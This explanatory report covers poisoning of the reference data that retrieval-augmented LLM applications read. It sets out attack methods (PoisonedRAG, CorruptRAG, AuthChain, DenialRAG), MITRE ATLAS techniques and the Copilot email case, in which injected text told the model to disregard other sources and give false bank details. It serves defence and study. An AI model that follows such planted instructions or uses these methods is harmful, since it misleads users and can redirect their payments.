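# Poisoning of the reference data that LLM applications retrieve, and read-only versioned stores as a defence

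## What is reference data, and who can write to it?

Reference data is stored material that an application built on a large language model (LLM) gives the model to answer from, such as policy documents, product manuals, database records, web pages and saved notes. It is distinct from training data, which is the text the model learned from before the application existed. Reference-data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or removing reference data so that the application gives answers or takes actions that an attacker wants. The attacker does not have to change the model, but does need a write path, which is any route by which a person, program or model can change the reference data or something derived from it. One defence is to remove the write paths while the application is serving users, so that the running system can only read its data.

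A model answers a question using its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its input. The application assembles the input into a single text from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, and any other text the developer expects the model to need. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that facts held in the weights are expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. The weights also contain nothing about a company's private files or last week's rule change. So developers have the application look facts up and put them in the input.

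In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this design retrieval-augmented generation, usually shortened to RAG. They connected a text-generating model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words each, and showed that replacing the copy updates what the system can answer. An attacker can change the system's answers in the same way, because the design does not require the new text to be true.

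### From a document to an answer

In an invented example, a city council offers residents a housing-grant assistant. Its reference data consists of 2,048 passages from the council's grant rules and guidance. A passage is a piece of a document, usually a few hundred words, that the system stores and retrieves as a unit. One passage gives the household income limit as 30,000 a year. Someone changes the figure to 35,000. A resident whose household earns 33,000 then asks whether they can apply, and the assistant answers yes.

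Before anyone asks a question, a program takes in the documents, splits them into passages and adds them to an index. This process is called ingestion. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes a commercial service that does this automatically when a developer adds a file. By default, each passage is 800 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and overlaps the next by 400. With these settings, most sentences appear in two passages, so editing one figure in a source document normally produces two altered passages in the index.

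For every passage, the program also computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that texts on similar topics lie close together. The index is the searchable structure that holds the passages and their embeddings. Searching by embedding finds matches that a keyword search would miss. In OpenAI's example, the question "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% similarity with a sentence about the first lunar landing that shares no keywords with it, and only 28% with a sentence about eating a moon cake.

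At question time the application embeds the question and compares it with the index. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, write this out compactly. Let the store be $D = \{T_1, \dots, T_d\}$, let $Q$ be the question, and let $f_Q$ and $f_T$ be the programs that embed questions and texts. Each text gets a score

$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i)),$$

where Sim is a standard measure of closeness between two lists of numbers. The retriever keeps the $k$ texts with the highest scores, a set that Zou and colleagues write as $E(Q; D)$. The application puts those texts and the question into the model's input, and the answer is $\mathrm{LLM}(Q, E(Q; D))$. Lewis and colleagues trained with $k$ at 5 or 10; OpenAI's service returns 10 results by default and up to 50 on request.

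The score measures topic and has no term for truth or authorship. As Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *TriShieldRAG*, a retriever will return any document that looks close to the query, true or not. In the housing example, the edited passage stays on the same topic and keeps nearly the same words, so it should rank about where it did before. The edit changes only $D$ and leaves the question, the model and the system prompt unchanged.

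### False facts and hidden instructions

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, distinguishes injected documents that serve as misleading evidence from those that carry instructions. The altered income limit is misleading evidence. The model reads the figure and reports it, as the council built it to do.

An attacker could instead add a line to the same passage telling the assistant to ask every applicant to email their bank details to a certain address. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user or operator. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can work because a model processes its whole input as one sequence of tokens, with no structural boundary between instructions and data.

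The distinction matters mostly for detection. Zou and colleagues note that earlier work could detect injected instructions with few misses and few false alarms, because instructions look odd in a reference document. A false figure such as "35,000" does not look odd. Some cases fall between the two. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), which tests an LLM assistant for diagnosing faults in computer clusters, considers a corrupted runbook, the written procedure that engineers follow when something breaks. A runbook that names the wrong fix contains both a false statement about the remedy and a destructive command for an engineer to follow.

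### How this differs from poisoning the training data

Poisoning of training data changes the model itself. In a joint study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic planted 250 malicious documents in the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That was enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. After training, the behaviour is in the weights, so there is no passage to correct.

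Poisoning training data is also slow and uncertain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds for an attacker who posts comments on public web pages and hopes that they reach a training set. Of the pages sampled, 3.4% had comment sections. About 72% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got past the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives an inclusion rate of about 0.13%, so placing 250 poisoned documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Automated posting makes this feasible, but the attacker then has to wait for a developer to train a model on the data and release it.

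Graf and colleagues warn that undoing the damage may require retraining from scratch. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", cites tests in which methods for removing the influence of poisoned examples without full retraining often failed to remove the behaviour those examples had caused.

An attacker poisons reference data by changing text in a store. The change takes effect at the next index update or, for some kinds of data, at the next question. To undo it, the operator restores the text and rebuilds whatever the system derived from it. This is far easier than retraining, provided the operator knows which passage is wrong and still has a good copy. Even then, the old text can remain in search results briefly. OpenAI warns that results may include content from a removed file for a short period.

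Poisoning reference data is usually thought to require more access than poisoning training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) classes the poisoning of an agent's memory or retrieval base among attacks that require reaching a part of the system closed to ordinary web users, whereas anyone can publish text that a training crawler might collect. This is true of a locked document store, but not of every kind of reference data.

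### Who can write to each kind

Much of the attack literature doesn't settle whether an attacker could write to the store. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who can add one document per target question, and states that whether a real deployment would allow this is outside its scope. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) object that RAG poisoning work generally assumes write access, which is often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores. The objection is a good one, but how widely it applies depends on what the store contains.

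Curated documents are the hardest for an attacker to alter. A small staff writes or approves them, and changes take effect when someone publishes a new edition. An outsider needs a stolen account or must get a bad document accepted. Zou and colleagues also mention insiders, who can alter the documents without doing either.

Write access to synchronised sources is less tightly controlled, because the application copies data from places that people use for other purposes. The attacker in *TriFleetRCA* edits a wiki with many editors or a repository of runbooks, or gets text into the tickets and incident reports that an ingestion program indexes. They never access the machine that runs the model. A shared mailbox is even more open, because anyone who has the address can put text in it. The change reaches the application at the next synchronisation. For Amazon's managed service, AWS tells customers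 to synchronise whenever they add, modify or remove a file, and each run processes only what has changed since the last.

Lookup tables hold data such as prices, limits and opening hours in a structured database. AWS's *Sync your structured data store with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* describes connecting such a database to an application and refreshing it with a job. All the staff and programs that update the database can write to this data, and some staff may not know that an assistant answers from it. Knowledge graphs store facts as links between things, such as a grant, its income limit and the office that pays it. If software extracts those links from documents, anyone who can write to the documents can indirectly write to the graph. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several published attacks that manipulate graph evidence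 or the reasoning over it.

Nearly anyone can write to the live web. Zhang and colleagues studied deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions, sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, supplied 17–23% of the URLs that three open systems retrieved, and the systems often retrieved the same pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group. An attacker can therefore pick a page that agents already use and add a comment to it.

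In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes posting a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists on a personal website. Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. But publishing a page does not guarantee that a system will use it. When a Business Insider reporter published a rival page to claim the top spot, the chatbot still named Germain.

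Agent memory is the odd one out, because the writer is usually the model. An AI agent saves notes during its work and reads them back in later sessions. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes two arrangements, one in which the model itself calls a tool to save a note (as in ChatGPT) and one in which a separate program watches the conversation and decides what to keep. Dash and colleagues sort the writes by what sets them off:

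- An explicit instruction to remember something.
- A standing policy in the system prompt, for example to save whatever seems relevant.
- Compaction, when the system summarises a long history because the session is ending or the input is full.
- The completion of a task that the agent then writes up as a reusable procedure.

They find that agents typically have no check between deciding to save something and saving it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) adds that such agents routinely handle emails and documents from untrusted sources. Anyone who can supply text that the agent reads can therefore write to its store indirectly. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) counts any observation that can influence what the agent stores as part of the attack surface.

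*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, defines the memory after session $t$ as $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$, where $M_{t-1}$ is the memory before the session, $\tau_t$ is everything that happened in it, and $U$ is whatever writing the system does at its end. A poisoned email that the agent reads on Monday is part of $\tau_t$, so its content may be saved to memory. The agent may then retrieve that content on Tuesday, when the email itself is no longer in the input.

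### The write paths of the housing-grant assistant

Most applications mix these kinds. The invented housing-grant assistant has six write paths, and each could turn 30,000 into 35,000.

| Write path | Who can use it | What it changes | When answers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | Council staff with editing rights | The source documents | At the next index build |
| Document upload | Staff and partner organisations | Adds new documents | When ingestion of the file finishes |
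| Synchronised mailbox | Anyone who can send it an email | Adds messages and attachments | At the next synchronisation |
| "Save this correction" tool | The model, at any user's prompting | Adds notes that the assistant retrieves alongside the documents | From the next question |
| Index-building job | The program, and anyone who controls its code or credentials | Passages and embeddings | When the job writes to the index |
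| Administrator's account | The administrator, or whoever has the login | Everything above, and who else has access | At once |

The index-building job is easy to leave off such a list because nobody thinks of it as an author. But the assistant answers from the index and never opens the documents. If someone alters a passage in the index, a council officer who checks the official rules will find the correct figure, 30,000, while the assistant keeps telling residents 35,000. The same mismatch can occur in commercial services. AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base* describes two ways to update an index: change the source files and synchronise, or write to the index directly. For files in Amazon's S3 storage, AWS warns that direct changes do not appear in the source location and that the next synchronisation may overwrite them. The warning is meant to stop customers losing their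 own edits, but it also implies that inspecting the source files would not reveal a direct write by someone else.

The correction tool requires the least access and has the widest reach. *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026) describes a system that also adds to its own reference data. That system keeps its machine-written passages in a separate index, so an operator can roll them back without changing the original corpus. The housing assistant doesn't separate its additions, so a resident without an account can tell it that the limit rose to 35,000 in the spring, ask it to save the correction, and change the reference data for every later applicant.

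## How do a few planted or altered passages change an answer?

After the resident's false correction is added to the housing-grant assistant's store, the official passages there still give the income limit as 30,000. The false correction changes an answer only if the retriever returns it when someone asks about the limit and the model bases its answer on it rather than on the other passages in its input or what it learned in training. Researchers have measured both steps, mostly with public factual questions and attackers who add one to five passages per question.

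### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

Zou and colleagues state the problem formally in *PoisonedRAG*, which is the name of both their paper and their attack. The attacker picks a question $Q$ and a false answer $R$, and adds a set of passages $G$ to the store $D$. The attack succeeds if

$$\mathrm{LLM}(Q, E(Q; D \cup G)) = R,$$

where $E$ is again the set of $k$ passages with the highest scores. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which this holds.

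A planted passage $P$ can influence the answer only if it meets the retrieval condition,

$$P \in E(Q; D \cup G),$$

which means that fewer than $k$ other passages score higher than $P$. The generation condition concerns what the model does with the passage. Zou and colleagues define it for the passage on its own, as $\mathrm{LLM}(Q, \{P\}) = R$. They reason that a passage which produces the false answer by itself will probably also do so alongside others. This version leaves out the competition, though. A passage can pass the test alone and still lose to two official documents that contradict it, so the first equation is the one that decides whether an attack works.

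With one planted passage per question, the success rate is roughly a product:

$$\text{success rate} \approx \Pr(P \text{ retrieved}) \times \Pr(\text{model answers } R \mid P \text{ retrieved}).$$

Zou and colleagues checked that both factors matter by testing texts built for only one of them. Texts that matched the question but made no false claim filled every retrieved slot on one question set, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time. Texts that made the false claim but weren't written to match the question filled 48% of the slots on the same set and produced the false answer for 69% of questions. On another set, they filled 99% of the slots and produced the false answer every time. A false statement about a topic already resembles questions about that topic, so it can often meet the retrieval condition by accident.

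### Why a large store offers little protection

Let $s_k(Q)$ be the $k$-th highest score among the genuine passages. The retriever returns a single planted passage if

$$S(Q, P) > s_k(Q).$$

The number of passages in the store does not appear in this inequality, so adding a million passages about football does not change the threshold for a question about housing grants. Only new passages close to the question can raise the threshold, and an attacker who targets one question can usually write a passage that is closer to it than documents written for general use.

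Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded for 97% of questions against a store of 2.7 million texts, and for 95% of the same questions against a chatbot built on 21 million Wikipedia passages. Five planted texts are about one in every 4.2 million passages in the Wikipedia store.

More correct material on the same subject does help. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 combinations of settings with two open models, Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b. Adding a second, clean copy of the store pushed the poisoned passage down by about 1.7 places in the ranking. Poisoning the second copy as well cancelled nearly all of that gain.

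The search method also affects how often poisoned passages appear. Compared with keyword search, a retriever that follows links between documents reduced the rate by 17 percentage points, and search by embedding reduced it by 4. These passages were written to repeat words from the question, which makes keyword search more likely to find them, so the gap might be smaller for other attacks. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the rate by 9 points.

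### PoisonedRAG: five texts per question

The attacker in PoisonedRAG cannot read the store or query the model that answers from it. In the black-box version they also know nothing about the retriever, while in the white-box version they have its parameters, which is realistic when a developer uses a retriever that anyone can download. Each planted text has one part meant to satisfy the retrieval condition and another, written by an LLM, for the generation condition. Each text took about two GPT-4 queries on average to produce.

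Zou and colleagues used three standard question sets, each with its own store of texts. Natural Questions draws on 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia, HotpotQA on 5.2 million from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO on 8.8 million from the web. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several documents. From each set, the researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers, chose a false answer for each, and planted five texts per question. The retriever returned five texts at a time.

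Across eight models, the black-box attack succeeded for 88–97% of questions on Natural Questions, 93–99% on HotpotQA and 89–96% on MS-MARCO. The white-box attack had similar success rates, apart from one result of 74%. The models were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna, all from 2023 or earlier.

The headline figure of about 90% comes from tests with five planted texts and five retrieved, where planted texts made up 89–100% of the model's reference material. The model usually had little or no correct text to use, and Zou and colleagues had instructed it to answer from the contexts supplied. The result shows that an attacker can control most or all of the retrieved text, but it is much weaker evidence about how a model chooses between passages that disagree.

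Among 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the planted texts changed no answers in the black-box version and 0.4% in the white-box version. An operator who tests the system with a sample of ordinary questions would therefore probably not notice the attack.

Zou and colleagues also tried four simple defences:

- Rewording the user's question before the search lowered success from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.
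- Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text looks to a language model, could not catch most planted texts without also discarding many clean ones.
- Removing duplicates had no effect, because the LLM had worded each text differently.
- Retrieving 50 texts instead of five left the planted texts in a minority of about one in ten. The attack still succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions.

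Retrieving more texts helped most, but it requires more computation for each answer. This result is in some tension with Pereira and colleagues' finding that deeper retrieval raises exposure, but both can be true because a larger $k$ has two effects. It lowers the score a planted passage needs to be retrieved, and it adds genuine passages that compete with the planted one. When the planted passages would rank near the top anyway, only the second effect remains.

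### Five retrieved passages, with one or three planted

Suppose a resident asks the housing-grant assistant for the household income limit, and it retrieves five passages. The scores in this table are invented.

| Rank | No attack | One planted | Three planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant rules: 30,000 (0.86) | Grant rules: 30,000 (0.86) | Grant rules: 30,000 (0.86) |
| 2 | Guidance note: 30,000 (0.81) | **Planted: 35,000 (0.84)** | **Planted: 35,000 (0.84)** |
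| 3 | Documents to send (0.74) | Guidance note: 30,000 (0.81) | **Planted: 35,000 (0.83)** |
| 4 | How to apply (0.72) | Documents to send (0.74) | Guidance note: 30,000 (0.81) |
| 5 | Eligible homes (0.70) | How to apply (0.72) | **Planted: 35,000 (0.80)** |

Without an attack, the fifth-highest score is 0.70, so a single planted passage only has to score above that to be retrieved, even if it ranks below the grant rules. The model then receives the planted passage, which gives the limit as 35,000, along with four genuine ones. Only two of those contradict the false figure by giving the limit as 30,000, and the other two don't mention the limit.

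*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested almost this mix. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and gave the models documents, two-thirds of which were correct. When the false document was a genuine one with only the answer swapped, GPT-4o gave the false answer for 7.6% of questions. When they rewrote it to include endorsements from an authority and a recent date, that rose to 43.5%. The proportion of correct documents was the same in both cases, so the increase came from the wording.

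With three planted, three of the five passages give the false figure, two give the true one, and none are irrelevant. Zou and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rose with the number of planted texts among the five and was very high once they were a clear majority. But a majority of false texts doesn't always change the answer. In another experiment by Chang and colleagues, false documents made up between half and three-quarters of the input, and the rest contained real evidence for the correct answer. GPT-4o still answered 87% of questions correctly when half the documents were false and 80% when three-quarters were. GPT-3.5 answered 66% and 61% correctly.

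The likely reason for the difference is that clean passages are often irrelevant to the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked 50 Natural Questions queries and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer. Three planted texts therefore often compete with only one text that supports the correct answer, or with none. An attacker who alters a genuine passage does better still for the same effort, because the edit adds a false statement and removes a true one.

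### From five texts to one

Zhang and colleagues object that PoisonedRAG's planted texts have to outnumber the correct ones, which takes more effort and makes the attack easier to notice. Their attack, CorruptRAG, adds one text per question, which presents the correct answer as out of date and the false one as the latest information. One version uses fixed wording. In the other, an LLM rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that it can also affect related questions.

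Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of CorruptRAG on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They succeeded for 84–98% of questions, compared with 52–83% for black-box PoisonedRAG limited to one text. When the researchers added more correct material to the context, success on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14% for PoisonedRAG, but only from 97% to 80% for CorruptRAG.

AuthChain, an attack by Chang and colleagues, makes a planted document look complete and authoritative. The document covers every element of the question and the links between them, so it reads as a full answer, whereas genuine documents each supply a fragment. It also includes the endorsements and dates described above. The attack's average success rate across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and DeepSeek-V3 was 87% on HotpotQA, 82% on MS-MARCO and 78% on Natural Questions.

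Nearly all of AuthChain's advantage over PoisonedRAG comes from the second factor in the product above, how often the model gives the false answer once the planted text is retrieved. On MS-MARCO, the retriever returned a single PoisonedRAG text for 93% of questions, but GPT-4o gave the false answer for only 25%, which implies a rate of about 27% when the text was retrieved. For AuthChain, the figures were 91% and 84%, which implies a rate of about 92%.

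In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested planted passages of at most 100 words that name the correct answer and explain why earlier sources supposedly got it wrong, even though naming the answer might remind the model of it. Removing the denial lowered the attack's success rate by 17 percentage points on average across four models, more than removing any other component. Extra genuine passages barely weakened the attack on two small models. With one planted passage among 20, it still succeeded for 93% of questions on Mistral-7B and 83% on Llama-3.1-8B.

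*ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, plants a document that acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that changed it, and attributes the new, false answer to several authorities. On four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded for 86–91% of questions on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO. It matched or beat the best rival attack in all 12 comparisons, by up to 11 points. This ranking is tentative because each figure comes from a single run and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions.

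### Results on newer models

Most of these figures are for models that developers have since replaced. *ToxicRAG* is recent, but its models are small and much less capable than the best current ones. The best evidence on newer models comes from Zhurekbay and colleagues, who ran five attacks on the same eight models with one planted text per question. The table shows their success rates in per cent, averaged over the three question sets. The cheaper models are Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini.

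| Attack | Four cheaper models | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 55 | 34 | 54 | 41 | 43 |
| AuthChain | 74 | 52 | 63 | 38 | 44 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 77 | 46 | 84 | 79 | 52 |
| DenialRAG | 84 | 52 | 69 | 40 | 52 |
| Direct injected instruction | 78 | 45 | 94 | 55 | 37 |

Stronger models resist these attacks better on average, but not reliably. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to every attack in the table. DenialRAG succeeded about half as often against GPT-5.5 as against the cheaper models, but CorruptRAG was no less successful.

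Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, but cannot use that knowledge to tell whether a fact has changed since. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the numbers. If it is right, better models alone will not fix the problem, because the purpose of reference data is to supply facts newer than the model's training.

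None of these experiments included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, or any Claude or Gemini model. The closest models tested were GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. Newer models are probably still vulnerable to some extent, given how well CorruptRAG worked against GPT-5.5, but current attack success rates are unknown.

### How far the experiments carry over

Reported success rates for the same attack vary widely between studies. Zhang and colleagues report 85–89% for the rewritten version of CorruptRAG on GPT-4o, while Zhurekbay and colleagues, using the same question sets and the same type of retriever, got 36–57%. For AuthChain on GPT-4o, the original range is 81–88% and the later one 38–67%. The later rates are lower probably partly because Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the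 unattacked system answered only 70–83% of questions correctly, so some attacks succeeded on questions it would have got wrong anyway. The ordering of attacks and the broad size of the effect are more reliable than any single percentage.

The success rates are somewhat noisy because most of these papers count an attack as successful whenever the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response mentions it only to reject it. When Zou and colleagues checked responses by hand, the black-box success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and hardly changed for most other models. However, they had asked for short answers, and the gap between automatic and manual scoring could be larger for a model that writes longer, more careful ones.

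In all these attacks, the attacker knows the target question in advance. For the housing-grant assistant, this is a realistic assumption, since anyone can guess that residents will ask about the income limit. The exact wording is harder to guess but seems to matter little, since rephrasing the question lowered AuthChain's success rate by at most six points. Longer interactions make the attacks harder. After three rounds of related conversation, AuthChain's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 52–72% against an agent that ran its own searches in several steps.

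Small test stores are a problem mainly for *ToxicRAG*. Its stores for Natural Questions held only 115–127 clean passages before the experiment added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of each store was poisoned. On average, more than two of the five retrieved passages were planted, including some written for other questions, and each took a place that a clean passage might have filled. The MS-MARCO test is more informative because its store held 9,139 clean passages. A planted passage reached the top five for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded for 61–63%. Most failures occurred when no planted passage was retrieved, since the models repeated the false claim nearly every time it was in the retrieved text.

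The experiments probably understate the danger in one respect, because they use public facts, which a model may have learned in training and can compare with the planted text. A model will not have learned a council's current income limit, and a private store may state it only once or twice, so little would contradict a planted passage. But a well-kept store could repeat the limit in several documents, and Pereira and colleagues' results suggest that this would help. Chang and colleagues list private stores and specialised fields with strict checking among the settings they have not tested.

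The largest assumption in these experiments is that an attacker can write to the store. Every experiment placed the planted text directly in the store or its index. Zou and colleagues tested on a downloaded copy of Wikipedia, so no editor could have reverted the changes. They cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, which makes the assumption plausible for stores built from Wikipedia but is little evidence about a council's document system.

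## How does MITRE ATLAS classify these attacks, and which cases does it record?

The experiments on planted passages started with the false text already in the store. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also covers how an attacker gets such text into the store, and it includes cases in which researchers did so in commercial products. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks.

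### How MITRE organises the catalogue

ATLAS has four main types of entry:

- A tactic is something the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as gathering information or getting into the system.
- A technique is a way of achieving it. Each technique has a number, such as T0070 for RAG Poisoning, and some have sub-techniques.
- A mitigation is a measure that may prevent a technique or limit its effects.
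- A case study describes an attack that someone carried out, and MITRE labels it either an exercise or an incident.

The July 2026 edition of ATLAS contains 16 tactics and 37 mitigations, and its case numbers run from 0 to 67 (MITRE, 2026). In September 2025, it had 15 tactics, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). MITRE (2026) announced in May 2026 that it would move to monthly releases, so some grades and links in the July edition may already have changed.

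Since September 2025, ATLAS has also given each technique a maturity grade, which indicates how strong the evidence for its use is. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked against a realistic system, for example in a security test. "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. PoisonedRAG and similar experiments would by themselves justify only "Feasible". The grade does not measure how often an attack succeeds or how much harm it does.

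### The techniques, in the order an attacker would use them

Seven techniques apply directly to reference data. An attacker would probably use them in roughly the order below, though few attacks need all seven. The last two rows are for comparison.

| Technique | Tactic | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (T0064) | Reconnaissance | Demonstrated |
| Retrieval Content Crafting (T0066) | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
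| RAG Poisoning (T0070) | Persistence | Demonstrated |
| False RAG Entry Injection (T0071) | Defense Evasion | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) | Persistence | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | Persistence, Defense Evasion | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099) | Persistence | Feasible |
| Training Data Poisoning (T0020) | Persistence | Realized |
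| Erode Dataset Integrity (T0059) | Impact | Demonstrated |

The attacker first finds out what the application reads. MITRE suggests doing this by reading public documentation, or by questioning the system and watching for references to its sources. Anyone who asks the housing-grant assistant about its sources might learn that it uses emails sent to the grants mailbox.

Retrieval Content Crafting means writing text that the application will retrieve in response to a user's question and that will then influence the user. The attacker can do this before gaining access to the target. The text still has to get into the store, either through a break-in or through the application's ordinary ingestion.

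MITRE defines RAG Poisoning as injecting malicious content into indexed data to contaminate a later conversation. The content can be false information, hidden instructions or both, so the same label covers an altered income limit and a line asking applicants for their bank details. The definition focuses on adding documents. Changing the limit from 30,000 to 35,000 in an existing document fits it reasonably well, but deleting the passage that gives the correct limit does not. For training data, by contrast, MITRE explicitly includes adding, removing and modifying samples.

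False RAG Entry Injection exploits the way an application pastes retrieved passages into the model's input. The application usually marks where each passage begins and ends, and may add a title, author and date. An attacker who knows this format can imitate it inside an email. The store then contains one email, but when the application retrieves it, the model's input appears to contain two documents. The second could be titled "Grant rules, new edition" and name the council as its author. MITRE notes that this gets past tools that monitor the data. The false document is also harder to delete, because it has no entry of its own and the operator has to find the email that contains it.

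AI Agent Context Poisoning has two sub-techniques. In one, the attacker gets the model to save something to its memory, and in the other, they plant instructions in a long conversation thread. MITRE describes memory as a user-specific database, so a poisoned memory would normally affect one person. The housing-grant assistant shares its saved corrections with every resident, so the effects of a false correction are closer to those of RAG Poisoning.

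MITRE's examples of Modify AI Agent Configuration include replacing an agent's knowledge sources. Anyone who can change the setting that selects which data the assistant reads can point it at a different store without altering any passage.

AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning covers data that an agent reaches through a tool, such as a database query or a document search. An earlier definition, preserved in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, covered only placing malicious content on the victim's system. Since 31 July 2026 the technique has included manipulating data in any source that the victim controls, trusts or connects to, including search indexes and third-party services. The technique overlaps heavily with RAG Poisoning, because many agents search their index through a tool. Its lower grade probably reflects how MITRE has labelled its cases, since there is no obvious reason why poisoning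 an index should be harder when the agent reaches it through a tool.

The boundaries are also unclear for the live web. MITRE suggests Drive-by Compromise for content on a website that the attacker controls. But a comment planted on Reddit, like those in the work by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, is on a site that neither the attacker nor the victim controls. The new definition of T0099 probably covers it, but only if Reddit counts as a connected source.

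### Why RAG Poisoning counts as persistence

MITRE defines persistence as keeping a foothold through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. A poisoned passage fits this definition because the attacker places it once and it keeps affecting answers after the operator restarts the application, resets every password or switches to a newer model. These common responses to a break-in or a misbehaving system don't remove the passage.

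This foothold is unusual because the attacker may never have had access to the system. For example, a stranger's email can remain in an index for months. The label also gives little information about the harm, which happens later, when a user asks a question. If the model then leaks a secret, for instance, that step belongs under Exfiltration.

Training Data Poisoning comes under Persistence too, although there the foothold is in the trained model and not in a stored passage.

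ATLAS lists Erode Dataset Integrity under Impact because the attacker's goal is to damage the data, making it less useful or less trusted and wasting people's time on corrections. The same edit could fall under either heading, depending on the attacker's goal. Someone who raises the income limit to get a grant is poisoning the store. It would be erosion if they scattered errors through the rules until the council stopped trusting its assistant.

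### The six write paths in ATLAS terms

The housing-grant assistant's write paths map onto the catalogue unevenly.

| Write path | Nearest ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|
| Editors | Valid Accounts (T0012) if the attacker uses a stolen login, then RAG Poisoning |
| Document upload | RAG Poisoning |
| Synchronised mailbox | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) if the email contains instructions, then RAG Poisoning |
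| "Save this correction" tool | AI Agent Context Poisoning, and in effect RAG Poisoning |
| Index-building job | AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010) if the attacker tampered with its code before the council installed it, then RAG Poisoning |
| Administrator's account | Valid Accounts, then Modify AI Agent Configuration or RAG Poisoning |

RAG Poisoning appears in every row, so a defender cannot tell from the label alone which route to close. The techniques for getting in are more specific, but they don't cover every case. MITRE defines Prompt Infiltration in terms of malicious prompts, which leaves out an email that only gives a false income limit. An operator who plans defences from ATLAS therefore still needs a separate list of who can write to the store.

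### The Microsoft 365 Copilot email

In August 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity got Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, to give a user the wrong bank details for a payment. Copilot searches a store that includes the emails a user receives, so an outsider can add to that store by sending an email. MITRE records the exercise as case CS0026. This attack is separate from EchoLeak, a flaw in the same product that Aim Security made public in June 2025.

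The steps correspond to ATLAS techniques as follows:

1. The researchers knew that Copilot indexes incoming email (Gather RAG-Indexed Targets, T0064). They also knew how it marks retrieved text (Special Character Sets, T0069.000) and the name of its search function (System Instruction Keywords, T0069.001).
2. They wrote a passage that opens with the question "What are the bank details for TechCorp Solutions?" and answers it with the attacker's account (Retrieval Content Crafting, T0066).
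3. They put Copilot's own markers around the passage so that it would look like a separate search result (False RAG Entry Injection, T0071).
4. They added instructions to use only this email and disregard every other source (LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, T0051.001).
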